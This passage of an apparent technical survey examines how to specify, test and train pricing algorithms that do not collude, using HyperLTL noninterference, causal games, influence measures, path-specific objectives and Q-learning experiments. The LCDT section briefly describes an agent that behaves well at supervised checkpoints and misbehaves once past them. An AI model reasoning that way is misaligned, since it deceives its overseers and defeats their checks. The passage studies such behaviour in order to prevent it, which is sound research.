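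A single long run is sometimes enough. If an inspector knows that the seller remembers only last week, the inspector can compare two weeks of one run instead of two separate runs, as long as the seller's own last price was the same in both weeks and the rival's was different. Without that knowledge, the seller can always attribute a difference in its prices to something earlier in the history.

### The rule as a formula

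HyperLTL, the logic that Clarkson and colleagues introduced, can state such a rule exactly. It extends an older logic for single runs, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", by adding the phrases "for all runs" (∀) and "for some run" (∃). The rule for a seller can take this form:

∀π ∀π′. (price in π = price in π′) W (permitted inputs in π ≠ permitted inputs in π′)

π and π′ are any two runs, and W means that the left side must hold until the right side does, or forever if the right side never does. The formula therefore requires the seller's prices to be the same in both runs for as long as its permitted inputs have been the same. Permitted inputs are whatever the seller may use before setting that week's price, such as its costs, its stock and the date. The rival's price does not appear in the formula, so it can differ between the runs.

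The formula adapts one by Clarkson and colleagues that compares inputs only at the start of each run. No finite pair of records would count as a breach of the simpler rule "if the permitted inputs always agree, the prices always agree", because ten weeks of records can't show that inputs will agree forever.

A seller that sets prices partly at random would break this rule even if it had no rival. An inspector can fix this by treating the random draws as permitted inputs, so that both runs use the same draws. A looser rule would require only that the same prices remain *possible* whatever the rival does. Clarkson and Schneider's warning about such rules applies to a seller that may charge 8, charge 12, or copy its rival. Both prices are always possible, so the seller would comply even if it copied its rival in 99 weeks out of 100.

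The formula also compares only what is recorded about each run. Clarkson and colleagues give the example of a program whose output never changes but whose running time reveals the secret. Similarly, if the records list weekly prices but not the hour at which the seller posted them, a seller could vary the hour in response to its rival and still pass.

### Running two copies side by side

Most checking software examines one run at a time. *Self-composition* lets it compare two runs by combining two copies of the seller into one larger system. Both copies receive the same permitted inputs, while the rival's price varies independently for each. The rule then becomes "the two copies never charge different prices", which is a rule about single runs of the larger system. Clarkson and Schneider proved that the same construction works for any *k*-safety rule, using *k* copies. *Verifying Hyperproperties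 with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* uses it to check hyperproperties with existing tools for verifying industrial designs.

The difficulty is the number of combinations. If a seller has *n* internal states, a pair has *n*², and *n* itself grows exponentially with the number of variables in the program. Clarkson and colleagues built a prototype checker whose running time was exponential in the size of the program, and called it "impractical for real-world programs".

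If a seller's policy is small enough, an inspector can check it without special software. Suppose a seller chooses among 15 price levels and remembers last week's two prices, its own and its rival's. Its policy is a table with 15 × 15 = 225 entries, each giving a price for the coming week. The inspector sorts the entries into 15 groups, one for each value of the seller's own last price. The entries in a group cover the rival's 15 possible last prices, so the seller ignores its rival if and only if all the entries within each group give the same price. Comparing the first entry in each group with the other 14 takes 15 × 14 = 210 comparisons. The two-price market has four entries and needs two comparisons, and the forgiving punishment policy fails both.

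(The formula asks for slightly less than the table test. If the seller never charges a certain price whatever its rival does, the group for that price never comes into play.)

A table chosen at random would almost certainly fail this test, because only 15¹⁵ (about 4 × 10¹⁷) of the 15²²⁵ (about 10²⁶⁴) possible tables ignore the rival. A program that learns by trial and error will also leave many entries at whatever values its early experiments produced, because the situations they cover rarely arose. These entries break the rule even if they have nothing to do with punishment. An exact test would therefore fail almost every learned table that has a column for the rival's price, whether or not the seller colludes.

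The table also grows quickly with memory. It has 50,625 entries if the seller remembers two weeks, and about 3 × 10²³ if it remembers ten. A neural network has no table to read, because it computes each price from its inputs using many learned weights. An inspector can still feed it pairs of invented histories that differ only in the rival's prices, as Harrington suggested. Any pair that gives different results proves a breach, but even a million matching pairs can't rule out a breach in the histories that weren't tested. Requiring exactly equal results is also unrealistic for a network that sets prices on a continuous scale, because almost any weight on the rival's price will move the result by a fraction of a cent. It is much easier to build a seller that never receives the rival's price, and a later section covers experiments with such sellers.

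### Sales carry the rival's price

Demand would cause no difficulty if sellers could observe it directly, because it would then be a permitted input, the same in both runs. Both sellers could adjust their prices to it, and their prices would be correlated without either influencing the other. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean similarly distinguishes sharing information from passing it on, and argues that nondeducibility, a competing security definition, is about sharing. Noninterference tolerates common causes, which is right when the cause is a drought or a reading list. But two copies of the same pricing program also pass if they ignore each other's prices, even if both return a price of 12. A program that reads its rival's code passes too, unless the inspector lets the rival's code differ between the runs.

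But a bookseller observes its own sales rather than demand, and those sales also depend on its rival's price. When A charges 12, it earns 4 if B also charges 12 and 1 if B charges 8. If A's sales are not a permitted input, its next price has to be the same in both cases. Then A can't respond when the students have all bought their books, because a fall in demand and a price cut by B both show up in its sales. It could use only what it knew in advance, such as its costs and the date. A reinforcement learner couldn't be trained under this version of the rule, since it learns from its profit, which depends on its sales.

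The rule is too weak if it permits sales as an input. A seller can then infer a rival's price cuts from its own profit, punish them, and still comply, because it always charges the same price after the same sales.

The result also depends on when the runs begin. The 210 comparisons test a finished table, so a program that settled on 12 because its rival punished price cuts during training would pass if it afterwards charged 12 regardless of what anyone did. If the runs included the training period, the program would fail, but so would nearly every other program that learned in a market with rivals.

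### Permitting a channel and limiting it

Security researchers encountered this problem with passwords. A login page has to reveal whether a password is correct, so strict noninterference would forbid login pages. *Declassification* allows specified information to be revealed and forbids revealing anything else. Clarkson and colleagues express this in HyperLTL by requiring two runs to look the same to an outsider only when the entered password was correct in both or wrong in both.

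For a seller, the named channel could be its total sales over the past quarter. It could then follow demand slowly, but could not respond to a price cut the next week. In the book market, B could now undercut A for 13 weeks before A found out, gaining 2 a week. The threat that A would then charge 8 forever would still deter B if δ¹³ is at least one half, which requires a weekly δ of about 0.95, compared with 0.5 when A has weekly information. A real company that discounts the future by 10% a year has a weekly δ of about 0.998, so a quarter's delay would make little difference to it. The delay would matter more for a learning program set up to value the near future much more heavily.

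The rule could instead name a component that information must pass through. Mardziel describes policies that let information pass from one part of a system to another only through a third, such as an encryption device. A seller's sales figures could go to a forecasting program, which would send only its forecast to the pricing program. An inspector could then concentrate on the forecaster. This design is sensible, but a forecast of weak demand may be all the pricing program needs to punish. Inspecting the parts separately is also not enough, because two programs that each satisfy noninterference can violate it when they run together.

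Another approach limits how much information gets through. *Information-Theoretic Opacity-Enforcement in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) measures a leak as the observer's uncertainty before an observation minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

leak = H(Z) − H(Z | Y)

Z is the secret, Y is the observation, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If B is equally likely to charge any of 15 prices, A starts with about 3.9 bits of uncertainty. Even a limit of one bit per week would let A learn whether B cut its price, which is all A needs to know to follow a punishment policy.

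The limit therefore has to be well below one bit. Suppose B charges 8 or 12 with equal probability, and A's sales figures are noisy enough that A guesses right three times in four. That leaks about 0.19 bits a week. But if B keeps the same price for nine weeks, A can take the majority of its nine guesses and be right about 95% of the time. The amount also depends on the measure. Clarkson and colleagues discuss min-entropy, which measures how much an observation improves a single guess, and by that measure the same signal leaks 0.58 bits. Limits on quantity seem to mean little for a seller unless they also cover long periods, but such limits make it harder to learn about demand.

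### Training agents on formulas

Whatever the right formula is, someone still has to produce a seller that satisfies it. *HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, NeurIPS 2025) trains agents directly on HyperLTL formulas. Its running example is a grid of nine cells with three fires and two trapped people. A firefighting agent has to put out the fires and a medical agent has to reach the victims. The two must stay within two cells of each other, and the medic may not enter a burning cell until the firefighter has put out the fire there.

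The formula begins "for every run of the firefighter, there is a run of the medic such that". A learning algorithm can't search through all runs for a suitable one, so Hsu and colleagues replace "there is" with a function, a step called Skolemization. In arithmetic, "for every x there is a larger y" becomes "for every x, f(x) is larger than x", and f(x) = x + 1 works. In the fire example, the algorithm has to learn a function that takes the firefighter's run and returns a run for the medic.

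The rest of the formula then becomes a number, its *robustness*, which measures how far the agents are from breaking or meeting the formula. "Distance below 3" scores 3 minus the distance, so agents two cells apart score 1 and agents four cells apart score −1. "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher. "Always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" takes the highest. At every step, the agents' reward is the score of their runs up to that point, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains them on that reward.

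Hsu and colleagues compared this with the same algorithms trained on hand-designed rewards. They took the reward for the treasure task from earlier work and wrote the others themselves:

| Task | What ties the agents together | Result with the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Fire and rescue, nine cells | Staying close; waiting for fires to go out | Victims reached in 144 steps on average, against 787 |
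| Two agents crossing a grid | Not colliding | Fewer steps on three of four maps; more collisions on two |
| Collecting undersea treasure | One agent collects while the other keeps to a time limit | In one comparison, 24.0 units of treasure against 3.2 |
| Matching dominoes | One agent completes the other's sequence | More complete matches, with five and six dominoes |
| Sharing one resource | Keeping the two shares nearly equal | 40 to 45 uses each per episode, out of an ideal 50 |

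The gains are large, but rewarding agents for obeying a formula makes obedience more likely without guaranteeing it, which matters if the method is used to enforce a prohibition. On one map, agents trained on the formula averaged 0.53 collisions per evaluation, compared with 0.28 for agents trained on the hand-made reward. Adding a *shield*, a separate mechanism that blocks unsafe moves, eliminated collisions on all four maps but usually made routes longer.

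None of the tasks required independence. The closest was an early phase of the collision experiment, in which Hsu and colleagues changed the opening of the formula to "for all runs of the first agent and all runs of the second" and had the agents act independently. Even there, the formula's requirement was that they not collide. The other tasks mostly train dependence, because the function that replaces "there is" makes one agent's behaviour depend on another's.

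A trainer could adapt the scoring method by running the same seller twice, with the same permitted inputs but different rival prices, and subtracting the gap between the seller's two prices from its reward. A seller that always charges 12, or always 8, would avoid this penalty, so the reward would also have to include profit.

HypRL also gives its agents a view of the whole environment, which competing sellers don't have. Its successor, *HyPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), drops that assumption and has each agent act on its own observations. On one of the hardest maps of a benchmark based on the video game StarCraft II, a team rewarded for following a formula with no "there is" in it won up to about 60% of its games, against less than 5% for the same algorithm with the usual reward. When a formula does contain "there is", so that one agent has to depend on another, a second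 network learns to predict the other agent's path from what the first has observed. The first agent can therefore still depend on the other without seeing it, because the prediction replaces the missing observation. A seller that profits from knowing its rival's price could likewise learn to predict it from sales.

*Hyperproperty-Constrained Secure Reinforcement Learning* (Bonnah, Nguyen and Hoque, 2025) comes closer to what a seller would need, because it keeps the ordinary reward and adds the hyperproperty as a constraint. Its constraints use HyperTWTL, a relative of HyperLTL that can express time limits. The method outperformed two other learning algorithms on a task in which a robot picks up and delivers goods.

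Their constraints concern security and *opacity*, which means keeping an observer from working out a secret. *Hyperproperties for Robotics* (2019) shows how to write one version of opacity as a formula, which requires two runs in which the robot acts differently but the observer sees the same thing. Opacity limits what an agent reveals, whereas an independence requirement limits what information it uses. A cartel member could satisfy an opacity constraint by punishing its rivals in a way that a regulator can't distinguish from ordinary price changes.

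To train an independent seller this way, one would keep profit as the reward and replace opacity with the formula for sellers as the constraint, including some permitted channel for sales. The constraint would still treat a one-cent price change the same as a price war. Measures of causal influence avoid this by measuring the size of the response.

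## Causal influence between agents, and training an agent to disregard it

To measure how much seller A influences seller B, an inspector has to change something about A and watch B. The inspector could override A's price for a week, as in the forced-cut test, or replace A's whole pricing policy and tell B about the new policy before B chooses its own. These two tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of sellers, so a rule against influence has to specify which test applies.

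### Changing a price or changing a policy

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced *causal games*, which distinguish the two. A causal game is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Chance sets some of the variables (such as demand), agents set others (such as prices), and the rest are the agents' payoffs. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. For each of these variables, an extra layer of the diagram has another variable for the rule that determines it. The rule that determines a price is the seller's policy, and an arrow from A's policy to B's means that B's best policy may depend on A's.

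Overriding a price is a *post-policy* intervention, because every agent has already chosen a policy and can't revise it. Replacing a policy is a *pre-policy* intervention if the other agents learn of it in time to adapt.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate the difference with a job market. Half of all workers are hard-working and half are lazy, and a firm sees only whether an applicant went to university. In one equilibrium, everybody goes, and the firm hires every graduate but would hire at most 60% of non-graduates. In a variation, a lottery sends half the workers to university at random. If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, it keeps its rule and turns away at least 40% of the non-graduates. If it learns about the lottery before choosing its rule, it can't use a degree to tell who is hard-working, so its best rule is to hire everybody.

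Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend the framework to changes that some agents know about and others don't. One of their examples has a leader, who plays top or bottom, and a follower, who plays left or right:

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays top** | Leader 2, follower 1 | Leader 4, follower 0 |
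| **Leader plays bottom** | Leader 1, follower 0 | Leader 3, follower 2 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the equilibrium is top and left. If somebody forces the leader to play bottom without telling the follower, the follower stays at left, and an inspector would conclude that the follower's choice doesn't depend on the leader's. If the follower knows, it switches to right, and the inspector would conclude the opposite. The leader earns 3 if it announces the change and 1 if it doesn't. (The paper's text puts the second figure at 2, which doesn't match its own payoffs.)

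The same thing can happen in the book market. Suppose A follows the unforgiving policy of charging 8 forever after any cut. If B is patient, one of its best replies is "always charge 12", a policy that ignores A's prices. The table compares this seller with three others.

| B's policy, and why B has it | After a forced cut in A's price | If B learns beforehand that A will always charge 8 |
|---|---|---|
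| Always 12, because A would punish a cut | Stays at 12 | Changes its policy |
| Unforgiving, because A's policy is too | Drops to 8 | Changes its policy |
| Copies A's last price, on its owner's fixed instruction | Drops to 8 | Keeps its policy |
| Always 12, out of habit | Stays at 12 | Keeps its policy |

A rule against depending on a rival's policy would be far too broad, because any seller that looks for the best reply to its competitors breaks it, even in a competitive market. A rule against depending on a rival's price is narrower, but B, the seller in the top row, complies with it despite charging 12 only because of A's threat. That may be acceptable, because A would break the same rule, and without the threat B would have no reason to stay at 12.

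Hiding information from an agent doesn't always make its policy independent of another agent's. Mishra and colleagues show that hiding a worker's education from a firm would satisfy a requirement that the firm's hiring rule be independent of the worker's policy. This works because education matters to the firm only as a clue about the worker. B's price, however, directly affects A's profit, so A's best policy can still depend on B's policy even if A never sees B's price.

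An accusation about a particular week can be even harder to settle. Suppose B matches A's last price with probability 0.9, and that week A charged 12 and B followed with 12. Whether B would have charged 8 if A had charged 8 depends on how B randomises. If B tosses one weighted coin to decide whether to match, the coin must have come up "match", so B would certainly have charged 8. If B makes a separate random draw for each price it might see, it would have charged 8 with probability 0.9. Both mechanisms produce the same behaviour, so no amount of price data can distinguish them. Hammond and colleagues note that infinitely many mechanisms usually fit the same probabilities, and they assume separate draws unless more is known about the mechanism.

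*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) proves that, under a standard definition of cause, a group's choices caused an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy that would have prevented it while everyone else followed the model. In the book market, this makes A's price cut the cause of B's retaliation. That is true, but a rule against collusion is aimed at B, the seller that retaliates.

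### Influence in bits

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put a number on the effect of one agent's action on another's. Their measure compares the probabilities of B's possible actions, given what A did, with the same probabilities averaged over everything A might have done instead:

influence of A on B = D( p(b | a, s) ‖ Σ p(b | a′, s) p(a′ | s) )

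Here *a* is A's actual action, *a′* ranges over the actions A could have taken, *b* is B's action, and *s* is whatever else B observes. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. If A can affect several agents, the measure is the sum of A's influence on each.

Suppose A tosses a fair coin to choose between 8 and 12, and B then matches A's price with probability 0.9. Given A's price, B's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Averaged over A's two prices, they are 0.5 and 0.5. The influence is therefore

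0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

A seller that always matched would score 1 bit, and one that ignored A would score 0.

A common cause can produce the same records without either agent influencing the other. Suppose a trade newspaper's demand forecast is equally likely to be strong or weak. A charges 12 when it is strong and 8 when it is weak, and B does the same except in one week in ten, when it charges the other price. Their prices again match 90% of the time, and a calculation from the prices alone gives 0.53 bits. But forcing A's price to change would not move B's, so the causal influence is zero. The formula gives this answer only if *s* includes the forecast. Jaques and colleagues could avoid the problem in their first experiment because they had B's policy and could feed it different actions directly. An inspector with only price records has to know about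 every common cause to calculate the influence correctly.

The measure does not reflect how far B's price moves. If B always responds to a cut by lowering its price from 12 to 11.99, it scores 1 bit, the same as if it dropped to 8. Jaques and colleagues write that other measures of divergence can replace this one, and for sellers the gap between B's average prices would be more useful. In the coin-toss example, B averages 11.6 after its rival charges 12 and 8.4 after its rival charges 8, a gap of 3.2. For a seller that responds by one cent, the gap is 0.01, so a regulator could allow that response and still forbid a price war.

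### Rewarding influence, and penalising it

Jaques and colleagues wanted agents to influence each other more. They used two simulated worlds in which agents collect apples and have an incentive to do so at the group's expense. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. In Harvest, the agents share a stock of apples that they can exhaust. The researchers rewarded some agents both for collecting apples and for influencing the others. Groups with such agents eventually collected significantly more apples than groups of ordinary learners, and more than learners that could see everyone's actions but got no reward for influence. In Harvest, agents without the influence reward hardly learned at all.

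One of the influencers in Cleanup learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so when it moved, another agent could infer that there was an apple it couldn't see. In a further experiment, the agents could send each other symbols, and the best results in Cleanup came from rewarding the sender only for influence, not for apples.

The paper acknowledges that an agent might influence others in uncooperative ways, but argues that messages are safe in this respect because the listener learns only from its own reward and so will ignore a message that doesn't help it. When the agents are competitors, this doesn't protect their customers. A message that helps B earn 4 a week instead of 2 is bad for the people buying books, but B has no reason to ignore it.

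In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), each agent maximises control over its own future and treats the others as interference. This objective wouldn't make sellers independent either, because a seller has more control over its own profit when its rival is predictable.

Reversing the sign of the reward, to train sellers to have as little influence as possible, would penalise the wrong seller, because the reward in these experiments goes to the agent that exerts the influence. Suppose B punishes every price cut, and A cuts its price in one week out of a hundred. A's influence on B is about 0.01 bits in an ordinary week, when B does what it nearly always does, and about 6.6 bits in the week of the cut. Most of the penalty falls on price cuts, so A would learn to stop making them, which is what B's threat was meant to achieve.

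The penalty should therefore fall on B, for letting its price depend on A's. But B's average score can be too low. If A cuts its price once in a hundred weeks, B averages only 0.08 bits a week, and if the threat stops A from ever cutting, B averages zero. The trainer can fix this by giving A's possible prices equal weight in the formula, however rarely A charges them. B then scores 1 bit every week, including weeks when A doesn't cut its price.

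Like noninterference, even the corrected penalty misses punishment based on B's own sales (if the formula holds those sales fixed) and shared programs that ignore rivals' prices. B can also choose to accept the penalty. If the penalty is one unit of profit per bit, B nets 3 a week by keeping prices high with a threat, compared with 2 a week if both sellers compete. In this market the penalty deters nothing unless it exceeds 2 per bit, and a trainer wouldn't know that figure in a real market.

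### Taking away the reason to influence a rival

A trainer can leave an agent's effect on something out of the agent's objective instead of penalising the agent for it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for *delicate* parts of the world. A part is delicate if it is hard to say what state it ought to be in and easy for deliberate action to push it into a bad one. The paper's examples include a person's political beliefs and the market price of an asset, where deliberate influence may amount to illegal manipulation.

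An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a state if it could change its reward by controlling that state. In a causal diagram, such an incentive is possible only when a path of arrows leads from the agent's action through the state to its reward. A recommendation system, for example, can earn more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues break the path when they calculate the reward, while the real world stays as it is:

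1. Divide the state of the world into a delicate part, Z, and the rest.
2. Choose a default action, ā, that does not depend on what the agent is about to do.
3. Work out how Z would develop if the agent took the default action. Call this Z(ā).
4. Score each possible action *a* by the reward it would bring if Z developed as Z(ā), and everything else responded to *a* as usual.
5. Train the agent to choose the action with the highest score.

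Ordinary training maximises U(a, Z(a)), the reward when Z responds to the action. The path-specific objective is U(a, Z(ā)), so the agent can't raise its score by changing Z. Step 3 requires a forecast, which can come from simulating a trusted policy, applying a rule about how Z usually changes, or assuming that Z stays as it is.

Farquhar and colleagues first tested this on a small problem in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. When the person's position is the delicate state, the agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path, so it goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. It responds to the delicate state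 but doesn't act to change it.

Their other experiment used a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article, and treated users' preferences as delicate. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. It didn't stop the drift, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm.

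Now suppose the delicate state is the rival's price. Both booksellers are charging 12, B follows the unforgiving policy, and A is training on a path-specific objective that assumes B's price will stay where it is. A expects to earn 6 a week by charging 8 and 4 a week by charging 12, so it cuts its price to 8. B retaliates by cutting to 8 as well. A assumes B will stay there and now expects to earn 2 by charging 8 and 1 by charging 12, so it charges 8 from then on. B's threat to retaliate doesn't deter A because A's objective leaves out B's response. A wouldn't threaten B either, because a punishment that loses money now pays off only through its effect on B's later prices.

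An engineer can therefore give a program nearly the same order that Breyer thought no judge could sensibly give a firm. The seller can still plan ahead in other ways, by holding back stock for the start of term or pricing low to win loyal customers, which a seller that ignored the future would not do.

The default affects A's price in most markets, though not in the book market, where 8 is the better price whatever B is assumed to charge. Suppose each seller's best price is 4 plus half of its rival's, so that the competitive price is 8. If both sellers start at 12 and each assumes that the other will keep its current price, both move to 10, then 9, then 8.5, and approach 8. But if A's default is a forecast that B will always return to 12, A will keep charging 10. Because whoever sets the default has some control over the price, a regulator would have to approve the default.

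A rival can also exploit a seller that responds without considering its own influence. In the same market, B could hold its price at 12 and wait for A to raise its price to 10. B gains if the customers it gets from A's higher price are worth more than those it loses through its own higher price. B would then profit by committing to a price while A adapts, like the leader in Mishra and colleagues' game. Buyers would pay more even though A hasn't tried to influence anyone.

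A further difficulty is that step 4 requires the profit A would have earned at 8 if B had stayed at 12, which never happened. Farquhar and colleagues say that real-world experiments can't identify such quantities beyond a single time step, although a simulation can. A seller that learned from its actual profits would also learn about B's retaliation, so the trainer needs a good model of demand. Stability is also a difficulty, since Cho and Williams's short-sighted firms reached collusive prices without any interest in influencing each other.

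### Deciding as if nobody will react

Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, apply a similar cut to every agent at once. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the best effects, judged by forcing that action in a causal model. Under "lonely" causal decision theory, or LCDT, the agent first finds every path in its model from its own decision to a decision by any other agent, or by itself in the future, and cuts the last link in each. It then fills in the other agents' decisions from a fixed prior about what it will do itself.

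Suppose A's prior is that it charges 12 nine times out of ten. If B copies A's last price, A predicts that B will charge 12 next week with probability 0.9, whichever price A is considering. Charging 8 then looks better, as it did under the path-specific objective.

LCDT is meant to prevent deception. In one test problem, an agent passes through a series of checkpoints, some supervised and some not, and can't tell which one it is at. Misbehaving earns 4 at an unsupervised checkpoint, but at a supervised one it earns 1 and ends the run. An agent that considers how the supervisor will react has a reason to behave well until it is probably past the supervision. An LCDT agent always misbehaves, which Shimi and Hubinger count as a success because the trainers see the misbehaviour and can correct it. They also tried a milder version that lets the agent consider its effect on one further decision,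 and found that even this version fails their tests for deception.

LCDT would fail if applied literally to a shop, because customers are agents too. A would predict the same sales at any price and charge as much as it could. The prospect of a fine wouldn't deter A either, since a regulator is also an agent. Shimi and Hubinger admit that an LCDT agent can't ask a human to open a door, and they think LCDT is mainly useful for systems that simulate people without needing to affect them. For a seller, the cut would have to apply only to rivals, which would make it much like a path-specific objective with a prior in place of the default action.

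LCDT also depends on knowing which parts of the world are agents. If A's model represents B as a competitor that makes decisions, LCDT removes the link from A's price to B's decision, so A ignores B's retaliation. If the model contains only a "market price" that tends to fall for a long time after A lowers its own, LCDT has no link to an agent to remove, and A will avoid lowering its price just as a colluding seller would. Shimi and Hubinger suggest that language models may learn the concept of an agent from human writing, and that copying people's habit of seeing agents everywhere would make the labelling cautious, with doubtful cases labelled as agents. A commenter on their post adds that imperfect labelling would still suppress some manipulation. The problem is a little easier for sellers because a regulator can list the competitors, but somebody would still have to find where a learned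 model represents them.

Another objection is that the agent plans with a model its designers know to be false. If A bought all of B's stock, A's model would still have B setting prices next week for books it no longer has. The reply is that the agent uses the false model only when making the decision, and can otherwise keep an accurate model and go on improving it. This is a good answer when the agent decides only a weekly price, because the purpose is then to ignore B's reaction. It is weaker for an agent with more options, which could harm B badly for a small gain without foreseeing the consequences.

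An agent that disregards its influence on others can still be influenced by them. An LCDT seller may watch B's prices and respond to every change, so it can fail a noninterference test. The habitual seller in the earlier table, which always charges 12, passes that test even though it never had a reason to disregard anything. Which property matters depends on the purpose of the rule. Reward-and-punishment strategies need sellers that anticipate each other's reactions, so a rule against those strategies only has to remove the anticipation, and the seller can still use rivals' prices to estimate demand. A rule against using a competitor's confidential data has to restrict what information the seller receives.

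The forced-cut test can't establish whether a seller disregards its influence, because it doesn't distinguish competing from punishing. A better test would let the seller learn against a simulated rival that responds to any price cut by charging low prices forever. A seller that disregards reactions will undercut this rival, and will keep doing so each time the simulation restarts. A seller that learns to stay at 12 has probably taken the threat into account, though an inspector would also have to test it against a rival that never retaliates, to rule out that it stays at 12 out of habit.

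## Pricing algorithms that learn to punish price cuts

Two programs can learn to retaliate against each other's price cuts, and to expect retaliation, without anyone designing them to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had pairs of learning programs set prices in a simulated market for hundreds of thousands of periods. The programs couldn't exchange messages and started with no information about demand. They nearly always ended up charging more than the competitive price, and when the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other retaliated.

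### Two sellers with tables of values

Each seller makes a similar product at a cost of 1 per unit. Customers buy from A, buy from B or buy nothing, and their shares follow a *logit* formula, which economists often use to model demand:

A's share = e^((2 − A's price)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − A's price)/0.25) + e^((2 − B's price)/0.25) + 1]

A seller that charges more than its rival loses some of its customers but not all. den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, calculate that the competitive price in this market is 1.47, which earns each seller 0.223 per period. If both charge the monopoly price of 1.93, which maximises their joint profit, each earns 0.338. The sellers choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, and each remembers only last period's two prices.

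Both sellers use *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning seller keeps a table with one number, a *Q-value*, for each price it could charge in each situation. The number estimates the present value of all its profits if it charges that price now and the best-looking prices afterwards. A situation here is last period's pair of prices, so the table has 225 rows and 15 columns. After each period, the seller corrects the one entry it has just used:

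new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × highest value in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ is the weight on next period's profit, which is 0.95 here.

Suppose seller A in the book market uses this rule with α = 0.15, and both sellers have been charging 12. Charging 12 forever is worth 4 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 80. In A's table, cutting to 8 has a value of 82, so A cuts. It earns 6 that week, but B is about to retaliate, and A's new situation has a value of only 70 in the table. The value of cutting falls to 0.85 × 82 + 0.15 × (6 + 0.95 × 70) ≈ 80.6. This is still above 80, so A tries the cut again, and the value falls to about 79.4. A now prefers to charge 12. B's threat has changed A's policy, although A's table contains only past prices and expected profits and doesn't identify B as a competitor.

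Each seller also experiments by picking a price at random with probability e^(−βt) in period t. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, β is 0.000004, so a seller still picks at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2% of the time after a million. A session ended when neither seller's policy had changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions reached that point, usually after between 400,000 and several million periods.

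### The Collusion Index

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by placing the sellers' average profit on a scale from competition to monopoly:

Collusion Index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In the book market, the competitive profit is 2 and the monopoly profit is 4, so two sellers who average 3.7 a week score 0.85. The average score in the experiment's main setting was also 0.85. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, with 1,000 sessions each, the average ranged from 0.70 to 0.90.

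The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. It was still 0.76 when one seller's costs were half the other's. Letting a competitor enter and leave at random brought the index below 0.60 and made price cuts profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases.

The index measures the sellers' profit, not whether each seller's price depends on the other's. Den Boer and colleagues point out that two sellers that always charge the monopoly price would score 1, even though neither would punish the other for cutting its price. Calvano and colleagues therefore checked whether prices stayed high when punishment was impossible or pointless. Sellers with no memory of past prices scored only modestly above zero. When the researchers made sellers short-sighted by lowering δ to 0.35, the index dropped to 0.16. The spacing of the 15 available prices could account for up to 0.12 of that, because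 the exact competitive price was not among them.

### What happens after a forced cut

If two trained sellers both charge 1.78 period after period, their price history shows one of the 225 entries in each policy. The other 224 entries determine whether a price cut would pay. Calvano and colleagues had the complete policies, so they could intervene:

1. Let a pair of sellers settle on their long-run prices.
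2. Override one seller's price for a single period, with the price that would earn it the most if its rival didn't react.
3. Let both sellers follow their learned policies again, and record what they charge.

After one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival cut its own in the next period. Prices then climbed back, and in most cases returned to their old level after five to seven periods. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, the rival typically dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. This punishment could have been harsher, since 1.54 is above the competitive price. It still made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and cost the seller that cut first 3% to 4% of its discounted profit on average.

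When the forced cut was small, both sellers then went below the forced price before returning, which suggests that prices were not just drifting back because the system was stable. The seller that had made the cut lowered its price further as soon as it regained control, although its rival's last price was still high. This is hard to explain unless its policy had adjusted to the coming retaliation. Across the settings, harsher punishment was correlated with a higher Collusion Index (0.76).

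The sellers never learned to punish a price cut forever. Each seller kept trying random prices during training, so a pair that punished forever would soon have started a price war and never left it. The policies that survived could restore high prices after a random cut.

den Boer and colleagues show that a pair of sellers can pass the forced-cut test without being in a collusive equilibrium. Their example uses only the competitive and monopoly prices, a low one and a high one. Seller A charges the high price except after a period in which it alone charged the low one. Seller B charges the high price except after a period in which A alone charged the low one. If somebody forces A to cut, both sellers charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. The cut costs A money if δ is above about 0.27, so this looks like punishment. But A never responds to a cut by B. B could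 undercut A in every period and earn 0.368 instead of 0.338, and it fails to do so only because it hasn't learned that it can.

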